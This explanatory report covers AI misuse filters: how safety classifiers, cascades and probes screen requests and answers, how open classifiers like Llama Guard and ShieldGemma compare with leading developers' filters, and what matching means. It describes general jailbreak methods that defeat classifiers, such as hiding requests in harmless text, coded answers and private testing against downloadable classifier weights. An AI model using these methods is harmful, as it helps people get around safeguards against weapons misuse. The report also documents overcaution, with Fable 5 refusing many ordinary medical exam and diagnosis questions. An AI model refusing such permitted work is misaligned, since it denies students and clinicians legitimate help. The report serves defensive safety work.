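# Openly released safety classifiers as a way for smaller AI developers to match leading misuse filters

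## What a misuse filter does and what it means to match a leading developer

A misuse filter screens what users ask an AI service and what the model answers, and stops exchanges that would give real help with weapons, cyberattacks or other serious harm. It is built from classifiers, which are models that label text or images as allowed or not allowed and are usually much smaller than the model they protect. The largest AI developers run such filters on their own services. Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released classifiers that outsiders can run themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its method for building classifiers but not the finished classifiers. A smaller developer can therefore start with a good deal of free material. Here, a leading developer means the one whose safeguard against a given risk is the strongest in use. Whether a smaller developer's filter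 matches that safeguard depends a lot on how "match" is defined.

### Why a model that refuses still needs a filter

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training holds up less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's new flagship model, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote and ran the tests, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying. A filter adds a second obstacle, which can be a large one. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 86% of machine-written jailbreaks worked on the model alone and 4.4% worked once classifiers were added.

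A developer can also change a classifier much more easily than it can retrain a large model. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

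Neither company relies on the filter alone. OpenAI puts it between the refusals it trains into the model and a later stage in which staff and automated tools look for abuse and act against the accounts behind it.

### One exchange, step by step

In a chat service with a full filter, a classifier checks each request before the model answers. This check may cover more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the check on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a web page the user never saw can trigger it. Some developers add a narrower classifier. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* model card, Prompt Guard 2 looks for text that tries to override the model's instructions, whether or not the content is harmful.

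If the request passes, the model starts to write, and a classifier checks the answer either during writing or once it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that checks during writing. Its exchange classifier scores the answer in small batches as the model produces it, always together with the request, and one flag stops the rest of the answer. The classifier needs the request because a user can ask the model to answer in coded terms, and the answer may then look innocent on its own.

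Checking a user's request stops harm early, but it also blocks questions that the model would have handled safely on its own. A check on the model's answer intervenes only if the output itself is bad. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card mentions internal tests in which checking requests cut violations more than checking answers did, but also raised refusals more. Meta adds that other developers may see different results.

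The developer decides what happens after a flag. The simplest response is to block. Anthropic often re-runs a flagged biology request to Opus 5.5 on the less capable Opus 5 instead, and notifies the user. A developer can also use a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends the ones it flags to a classifier that uses more, which makes the decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company does this for biology and self-harm, using small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and a slower reasoning model to review it. Finally, the developer can let the exchange continue but log it, which can reveal an account that repeatedly sets off the filter.

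### Recall, false positives and flags

Four terms describe how well all this works. The counts below are invented for illustration: 1,000 exchanges, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The flag rate is the share of all items that it flags, here 59 of 1,000, or 5.9%.

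With these numbers, the classifier would raise too many false alarms on a real service, where harmful requests are much rarer than one in twenty. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier catches 80 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 999,900, which is nearly 20,000 harmless exchanges, so only about one flag in 250 is correct. Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's newest system on a month of real traffic, without acting on its flags, and measured a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. The classifier in the table would interrupt users forty times as often.

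When harm is this rare, the flag rate and the false positive rate are almost equal, so a low flag rate is good evidence that a filter rarely flags ordinary users. It is not evidence that the filter has high recall, because a filter that never flags anything also has a flag rate of zero.

In a cascade, the flag rate also depends on which stage is measured. The first stage of Anthropic's system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the 0.05% is the share the whole system would have refused.

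The fourth term is the threshold. Most classifiers produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which an item counts as flagged. A classifier that writes its verdict in words can also supply a score. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card derives one from the probability that the model assigns to the first token (word fragment) of its verdict. If the developer raised the threshold for the classifier in the table and changed nothing else, the classifier might catch 30 harmful items and wrongly flag 4 harmless ones. Recall would drop to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.4%.

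A recall figure means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. Scores that average over all possible thresholds can also hide large differences between filters. On one common score of this kind, where 1 is perfect, the old version of Meta's Prompt Guard reached 0.987 in English and the new one 0.998. But with the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%.

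### What "open" covers

Developers describe very different releases as open. A release with open weights lets anyone download the classifier's parameters and run it on their own machines. The clearest example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text against a policy that the developer writes. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use, change and deploy it. Google's ShieldGemma also has open weights. The *ShieldGemma* page lists text versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and an image version with 4 billion, which Google invites developers to fine-tune (train further) for their own use. Downloaders must first accept Google's licence, but according to the *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, this takes only a login and a click.

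Free access on application is a little different, because the owner of the weights decides who gets them. To download Llama Guard 4, applicants must give Meta their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and Meta warns that it may deny access if they fill in the form carelessly. The first Prompt Guard also required approval, which Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* listing describes as manual. Llama Guard 4's licence has conditions that Apache 2.0 lacks. These include a requirement that companies display a "Built with Llama" notice if they offer a product containing the classifier, and a right for Meta to end the agreement after a breach. For most small companies these terms are only a nuisance, because once they have the files they can do nearly everything with them that they could do with gpt-oss-safeguard.

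Open training data is a much bigger step than open weights, which can be released without it. With the data, a developer could see which kinds of request the classifier learned from, find the gaps and retrain it with additions. Prompt Guard 2's training data is partly open. Meta used a mix of public datasets, its own synthetic attacks and material from its attempts to defeat earlier versions, and outsiders can gather only the public datasets. For Llama Guard 4, Meta describes the mix of training data in a few lines.

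Anthropic, by contrast, has published the method behind its classifiers but not their weights. It starts from a constitution, a set of written rules on what is allowed, and has a language model generate training examples from it. Anyone may copy the procedure, but someone still has to generate the data and train the classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents what its developers believe to be the first deployable open classifier of this kind, in sizes of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. It appeared about a year and a half after Anthropic published the method, and it checks only requests.

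### Who the smaller developer is

The value of these tools depends on how much of the service a developer controls. A company that trains its own model controls all of it, so it can teach the model to refuse, put any classifier around it, and build a linear probe, a tiny classifier that reads the model's internal activations and takes almost no compute to run. The company also has to arrange all of its own protection.

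Other companies host an open-weight model that somebody else trained. A current example is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for local use. The host starts with whatever refusals the original developer trained into the model. Because the host runs the weights itself, it can add classifiers and probes as freely as if it had trained the model.

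A third group builds products on a leading developer's API, through which paying customers send requests to a model that stays on the leader's servers. These companies inherit the leader's filter, including its mistakes. When a classifier blocks a request to Opus 5 over the API, the customer's software receives a stop reason unless the customer has set up a fallback to another model. Customers can add a filter to enforce their own rules, but they cannot loosen the leader's filter or attach a probe to a model they don't hold. They are also starting to inherit the leader's monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system for detecting misuse by large customers that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

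A misuse filter protects only a hosted service, because it is separate software that runs on the operator's servers and checks only the traffic the operator sends through it. Anyone who downloads a model such as Muse Glimmer can run it without any filter.

### Three meanings of matching

A smaller developer that claims to match a leader may mean that it uses the same kind of tool, with classifiers on requests and answers, perhaps arranged in a cascade. This is easy to check, and free software provides much of what is needed, but it is weak evidence of protection because filters of the same kind can differ widely in quality. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that Anthropic built by broadly the same method. Per query, paid testers found serious vulnerabilities in the oldest nearly four times as often as in the newest.

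The claim may instead be that the filter matches the leading developer's measured performance, either with equal recall at an equal false positive rate on the same test items or with an equal result when equally skilled people try to break it. This claim is stronger and harder to establish. Meta declines to compare Llama Guard 4 with competing classifiers because each was trained on a different definition of unsafe, so a test written for one definition is unfair to the others. Flag rates are also hard to compare across products because they depend on who the users are. A chatbot for chemistry students and a general assistant could run the same classifier at the same threshold and have quite different flag rates.

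The third meaning is that the service leaves the same residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the filter running. Roughly, this is the number of serious misuse attempts, times the share that get through, times the harm a successful one can do. The filter affects the share that get through and may discourage some attempts, but the potential harm depends mostly on the model behind it. Anthropic, for example, diverts questions on virology or toxicology from Opus 5.5 to a weaker model but does not do so for Opus 5, because it judges Opus 5 less capable in biology. By the same reasoning, a small company with a less capable model could match a leading developer's residual risk with a clearly worse filter, but it would need evidence that its model is less capable in the domain concerned.

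Two filters may also score the same on a test while one leaves more risk, because its operator never looks at the logs and lets an attacker keep trying for days. If the classifier's weights are public, an attacker who guesses which classifier a service runs can download it and test prompts in private until one passes. This kind of feedback helps attackers. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system in 2025, it judged that the automatic grading had made the attackers' work easier than it would be in reality. Fine-tuning the classifier privately should make this practice less useful, but how much less is an open question.

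Even a leading developer's filter leaves some risk of misuse. Testers in Anthropic's paid programme found five attacks on the cascade that preceded the company's newest system. Each attack drew harmful detail on more than five of the target questions, but none drew answers to all of them in about the detail that an unguarded model gives. Experts outside the programme also got through with universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on most target questions in a domain, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

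A company that builds on a leading developer's API nearly matches that developer in all three senses, since its requests pass through the leader's filter to the leader's model. A gap probably remains because the leader may see a single business account where there are thousands of end users, and only the business can tell which users repeatedly attempt misuse. Companies that train or host their own models don't match the leader in any of the three senses by default, and free tools help them most with the first.

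## Setting the target: the filters that leading developers run

A smaller developer that wants to match a leading filter needs target figures. Anthropic has published detailed figures for weapons-related misuse, covering robustness, refusals and compute for several versions of its constitutional classifiers. OpenAI has described how it arranges its biology filter, and an outside group has tested its latest flagship model with that filter on and off. A university study of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how a strict filter can hinder legitimate users, an effect largely missing from average refusal rates.

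### Anthropic's first system

In February 2025, Anthropic announced a system with one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Anthropic trained both classifiers on synthetic examples based on a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A contractor supplied harmless questions to reduce false positives.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by giving outside participants ten forbidden questions and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version.

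That lighter version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. It used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. Anthropic tested its robustness with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks but did not repeat the bounty, so the 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak was a result for a different system. A smaller developer that aimed for both that result and the small rise in refusals would be aiming for something Anthropic had not yet shown in one system.

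A public demonstration that month went less well. Anthropic invited anyone to attack a guarded model with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak Anthropic judged universal. The automatic grading helped the attackers, and so did Anthropic's decision to leave the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that kept setting off the classifiers and retrained the classifiers once it found a weakness.

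### How the newer system works

Further testing revealed weaknesses in both classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the request classifier missed it, or get a coded answer past the answer classifier. Attacks like these also make the model less capable, so an attacker who uses them gets worse help than an ordinary user would. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. But because the loss differed so much between the two attacks, the researchers expect attackers to find new ones that weaken the model less.

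Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which also checks the request alone before the answer begins. Reprocessing the whole conversation for every new batch of the answer would take a lot of compute, but the classifier can store its earlier work and reuse it. It needed no special training because the team's existing request classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well on whole exchanges. Compute still rose by 50%, because the old answer classifier had been a smaller model.

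To reduce compute, the team built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a second one, which was about three times as large and fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, since a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra compute. It set the second threshold so that the larger classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that any developer can use in the same way.

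The cascade version cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the old exchange classifier. More than half of that gain came from updating the second-stage classifier and better optimising the software around it. Without the cascade, the updated classifier already needed only a third of the old one's compute. A smaller developer should probably look for savings of this kind before it adds a second stage.

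Using a linear probe as the first stage reduced computation even more, because the probe reads activations that the protected model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe that reads all of its layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

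The probe also stopped attacks nearly as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The team tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would matter to a service used by many scientists. It also has to be trained on the activations of the model it protects, so a developer that changes models needs a new probe but could keep a separate classifier.

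The probe and the separate classifier tend to miss different attacks, so they work better together than two separate classifiers do. The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second-stage classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

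Here *z* is a logit, a raw score that is positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. Suppose the probe gives an exchange +2 and the classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the threshold for blocking is zero, the answer continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it. The exact weights matter little, because equal weights did almost as well in the team's tests.

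### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues had paid testers attack four versions of the filter and also measured how much traffic each version refused in production.

| Version | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
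| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column is scaled so that the oldest version is 100. The newest version therefore uses 3.5% as much compute as the oldest filter, not 3.5% as much as the model. The oldest version is a later rebuild of the 2025 system, so the 0.073% in the table is not a correction of the earlier 0.38%. If the rebuild added about 23.7% to its model's compute, as the original did, the newest version would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the versions guarded different models.

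In each round, the testers received eight CBRN questions and had to find a single strategy that worked on all of them, for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000. Language models wrote a grading rubric for each question, based on the answer of a model without safeguards, and then counted how many rubric points the answer an attacker obtained covered. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

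Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack drew harmful answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the oldest version had drawn harmful answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours of work each. One attack on the exchange classifier had also drawn all eight, after 100 hours.

These rates are imprecise because they rest on so few vulnerabilities. If the newest version were as weak as the oldest, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Before testing the cascade, the team also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and began giving testers sample questions with their rubrics. The higher reward and the samples should have helped the attackers, so the improvement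 is more likely to be real. The evidence for the compute saving is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a handful of successful attacks.

A bounty also tests a system only against the people who take part, and experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report no such expert attack on the newest version, successful or not, so it is unclear how much better it would have held up. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are.

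The newest version refused 0.050% of traffic, somewhat more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The difference is about one query in 8,000, and the measurements come from different models and periods, so the increase is small compared with the eightfold saving in compute.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI has used more than one layer of protection for biology since at least June 2025, when it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was adding safeguards as its models improved in the field. Its biology filter is a cascade that ends in a reasoning model. According to the GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, the first tier determines only whether the content is related to biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack.

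The topic classifier is probably the easier of the two to copy. Its developer can train it on ordinary biology texts and doesn't need examples of dangerous requests or known jailbreaks. But it sends every harmless biology question on to the reasoning model. This adds little computation on a general chatbot, where few people ask about biology, but on a service for biologists nearly all traffic would go through the reasoning model. An attacker who can disguise the subject of the conversation may also find a topic classifier easier to evade.

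Flags have consequences beyond the exchange that triggers them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page says that business customers whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly score as high-risk first get an error and a warning email, then lose access to the model if the requests continue.

By November 2026, OpenAI counted blocking safeguards as one of four layers of protection (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The others are alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running the model in an isolated environment) and monitoring. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Once the public can use the model, alignment and controls built into the service matter more. OpenAI reviews whether the layers are sufficient together, so it may accept a weakness in one if another covers it. A smaller developer with less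 protection from the other layers would need a better filter than OpenAI's to be equally safe.

An outside test gives some idea of how much the filter contributes. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The tests included a set of requests for help with evading screening. Every configuration with full production safeguards refused all of these requests, but an early configuration with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this problem, OpenAI supplied an updated configuration that refused every request in the set.

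The configurations shared the same underlying model, so the classifiers presumably provided most of the protection in the early ones. This was only one task, and a filter that refuses a fixed set of requests may fail when people reword them. Still, the classifiers seem to have made up for a gap in the model's own refusals. A smaller developer that has put less work into refusal training, or that hosts someone else's model, will probably have more such gaps.

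### Cyber misuse needs a separate target

Anthropic's comparison of the four versions used only CBRN questions, so its figures can't serve as a target for filters against cyber misuse. Such filters are also harder to specify, because security staff looking for flaws in their own software ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework. OpenAI tested them on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra two and a half months earlier. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on higher-risk requests. It concedes that these limits block some legitimate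 vulnerability research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

The models also resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessor in early tests. After seeing this, OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the system card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In effect, OpenAI made up for part of the lost robustness by refusing more. A smaller developer can do the same, but it should report the extra refusals along with the robustness gained.

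The target can also change quickly. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale only two weeks after restricting its most capable cyber model, which had comparable capabilities, to vetted security teams. Once anyone can buy such a model, the filter has to prevent much of the misuse that vetting prevented before. A developer that sells only to vetted security firms doesn't need the same cyber filter as one that sells to everybody.

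### What a strict filter costs its users

A filter that flags only 0.05% of traffic can still affect some users heavily, because flags do not fall evenly across users. If 1% of a service's traffic is about biology and all the flags fall on that 1%, the filter blocks one biology question in twenty. The people affected are mostly students, doctors and researchers.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues measured refusals on this kind of question in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (July 2026). They tested Fable 5 on eight sets of biomedical questions, four text-only and four with images, and compared it with GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. They marked every answer against a fixed key and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions in six of the eight sets.

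| Question set | Content | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue samples | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
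| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |

On the text sets, the other three models refused between 0% and 0.4% of the questions. Of the MedQA questions it answered, Fable 5 got 96.6% right, at least as high a share as any of the others. But with refusals counted as errors, its score fell to 79.7%, the lowest of the four.

The refused questions were not obviously dangerous. In MedQA, 92.3% of them came from the part of the exam that covers basic science, such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, compared with 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. In RareBench, Fable 5 refused nearly every case of inherited metabolic disease in children, including phenylketonuria, for which many countries screen newborns. Rephrasing the RareBench prompt, which had described the model as an assistant to a specialist physician, helped little: when the researchers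 removed that description, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the questions it had refused before.

Okonkwo and colleagues had access only to the model's API, so they could not tell whether Anthropic's biology classifier or something else had produced the refusals. The classifier is the most likely explanation, given how broad it was at launch. It would also explain why 87.2% of the refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA were empty, since a classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything. The other refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning, which suggests that a check on the answer was triggered later.

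The researchers also noted that none of the 1,945 refused questions appeared to have gone to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's documentation described that model as the fallback. This may be because Fable 5, like Opus 5, gave API customers a fallback only if they set one up. If so, someone using Anthropic's own app might have received an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 where the researchers got a refusal.

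Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5, which Okonkwo and colleagues describe as an average of under 5% of sessions, is far below most of the rates they measured, but the figures have different denominators. The study counted individual questions, all of them biomedical, while Anthropic averaged over sessions, most of which presumably have nothing to do with biology. If 4% of sessions included a biology question and the classifier interrupted all of those sessions, the average would still be under 5%.

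The study probably describes the filter near its strictest, since Anthropic later narrowed it. The researchers also asked each question only once, so the rates could shift somewhat in a second run. Even so, the launch version is not a sensible target for a smaller developer. Anthropic put an unusually broad filter on an unusually capable model. A company that did the same with a weaker model would burden its users just as much but prevent less harm.

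### What a match would have to reach

The figures below are a reasonable target for a developer who wants a general assistant to match Anthropic's newest published filter on CBRN misuse. Most come from Cunningham and colleagues. The figure for biomedical questions is the level GPT-5 and the earlier Claude models reached on the text sets in Okonkwo and colleagues' study.

| Requirement | Level to reach |
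|---|---|
| Coverage | Every request, and every answer together with its request while the model writes |
| Paid attacks on eight CBRN questions | About one high-risk vulnerability in 200,000 attempts, and no attack that works on all eight |
| Attacks by outside experts | No universal jailbreak without substantial effort and automated tools |
| Refusals in general traffic | About 0.05% |
| Refusals of ordinary biomedical questions | 0.4% or less |
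| Added compute | Roughly 1% of the model's own with a probe, or 7% with a cascade of separate classifiers |

The developer has to meet these levels with the same classifiers at the same thresholds. Otherwise it could report robustness from a strict setting and refusals from a lenient one. The level for outside experts is the weakest in the table because it describes how the cascade was defeated, not how the newest version performs. The compute figures are estimates that again assume the oldest version added 23.7% to its model's compute.

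The target also dates from December 2025, when Anthropic measured the newest version's refusals. The filter guarded Sonnet 4.5 at the time, and Anthropic has since released much more capable models with broader biology filters. A smaller developer whose model is about as capable as Sonnet 4.5 in the relevant sciences can use the table as is. It would need a higher target for a more capable model and could use a lower one for a clearly weaker model.

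The figure for paid attacks is the hardest to prove. A developer whose testers found no vulnerabilities would still need about 600,000 attempts to show with 95% confidence that its true rate was no higher than the one Anthropic measured. Anthropic made about 200,000 attempts and found one vulnerability, so it has not shown this for its own filter either.

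## Choosing a ready-made classifier: Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and ShieldGemma

A developer who wants to reach those levels without training a classifier can start with one from Meta or Google. Meta's Llama Guard sorts requests and answers into harm categories, and its Prompt Guard detects attempts to override a model's instructions. Google's ShieldGemma checks text or images against a written rule about one type of harm. All three are free to run, but only Llama Guard has a category for CBRN weapons, and that category is very broad.

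| | Parameters | What it checks | What it returns | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Requests and answers, as text or as text with images | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Llama 4 licence |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million | Any text that a model is about to read | "Benign" or "malicious", with a score | Llama 4 licence |
| ShieldGemma | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Requests and answers in English | Probability that the text breaks the rule | Gemma terms |
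| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | Single images | Probability that the image breaks the rule | Gemma terms |

### How Llama Guard 4 handles a request

Llama Guard 4 is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. It takes a prompt in a fixed format and outputs its verdict as text. In Meta's example, a user asks how to make a bomb. The developer's software puts the question into a template from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The template specifies whether to check the user's messages or the model's, lists the harm categories with their codes, includes the conversation, and ends with an instruction to assess only the last message. Llama Guard 4 then outputs "unsafe" on one line and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons, on the next. For a harmless question, it would output only "safe".

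The service can act on this verdict before its own model writes anything. If the request passes, the software can run Llama Guard 4 again on the answer, with both the request and the answer in the template. This makes it an exchange classifier like the one in Anthropic's newer systems. But a developer would have to run Llama Guard 4 repeatedly on the growing text to stop a bad answer halfway, as Anthropic's classifier can.

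A verdict in words also gives the developer no threshold to adjust. The probability of the first token can serve as a score, as it does for Llama Guard 3, but some tools don't pass it on. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes a wrapper that lets developers call Llama Guard 3 from their own software but returns only the verdict and the categories. The wrapper does not support Llama Guard 4, partly because that version needs extra software to process images.

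### What Llama Guard 4 is made from

Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025. It built the classifier by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a much larger general-purpose model. Many of Scout's layers contain a shared component that processes every token, sixteen specialised components called experts, and a router that chooses among the experts. Meta removed the router and experts, kept the shared component, and fine-tuned the result as a classifier without further general training.

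The fine-tuning data came from two versions of Llama Guard 3, one for text and one for images. Meta added examples with several images and examples in other languages that annotators had written or Meta had translated from English. About three-quarters of the data was text only.

Llama Guard 4 runs on a single GPU. Meta distributes it at 16 bits per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 24 gigabytes, and the model needs a data-centre card or a large workstation card unless the developer compresses it.

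The licence has two terms that a smaller developer could overlook. Anyone who uses Llama Guard's outputs to train another model, and then releases that model, must start the new model's name with "Llama". A company that used Llama Guard 4 to label training data for its own classifier would have to follow this rule if it published the classifier. Meta also withholds the licence's basic rights for multimodal Llama 4 models in some cases. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so a company should check the acceptable use policy before building on it.

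The first Llama Guard appeared in 2023. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), which introduces a family of much smaller safety classifiers, describes it as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and six harm categories. The second version had 8 billion parameters. The third came in 1 and 8 billion parameter sizes for text and an 11 billion parameter size for text with images. The text versions cover English and seven other languages and use the same 14 categories as Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 can replace the two larger models directly, but Meta still sees a use for the smallest one on devices with little computing power.

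### Meta's own results

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on model answers from its own test set. The results below include F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Change in recall from version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 points |
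| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 points |

In English, Llama Guard 4 missed about three harmful answers in ten and wrongly flagged one harmless answer in nine. The precision follows from the definition of F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A recall of 69% and an F1 of 61% imply a precision of about 55%, which suggests that nearly half the flags were wrong. This figure is approximate because Meta averaged the results over several categories. The share of wrong flags would be even higher on real traffic, where harmful exchanges are probably much rarer than in Meta's test set.

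The classifier does worse in French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, missing more than half the harmful answers. But its false positive rate is also lower, so it flags less overall in these languages, and a lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall. The 20-point gain on conversations with several images is less impressive than it looks, because the earlier version accepted only one image and Meta gave it just the last one in each conversation.

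For a developer worried about CBRN misuse, the main problem is that the English figures are averages over 13 categories, so weapons count for one-thirteenth of the score, the same as defamation or erotica. A classifier could average 69% recall whether it catches every weapons item or none of them, so the developer has to measure recall on weapons separately.

Meta gives no figures for competing classifiers because they follow different definitions of unsafe. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Google tested LlavaGuard, an open image classifier from another group, on sexual images that Google had labelled under its own rules. LlavaGuard reached an F1 of 63% with its original instructions and 80% with Google's. Only the instructions changed, so a comparison using the original ones would have made LlavaGuard look much worse than it is.

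### One code for every weapon of mass destruction

Thirteen of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, privacy, intellectual property and false information about elections. Meta added the last category, S14, for attempts to abuse code interpreters, which let a model run code.

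This range suits a company that wants to moderate many kinds of content with one classifier, but the categories are too coarse for the gravest risks. Category S9 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as high-yield explosives such as cluster munitions. The one-line question about a bomb in Meta's example gets the same code as a detailed question about a nerve agent would. Cyberattacks have no category of their own. Meta lists hacking as its example of cybercrime, one of six groups of offences in S2 (non-violent crimes), which also covers arson, money laundering and drug offences.

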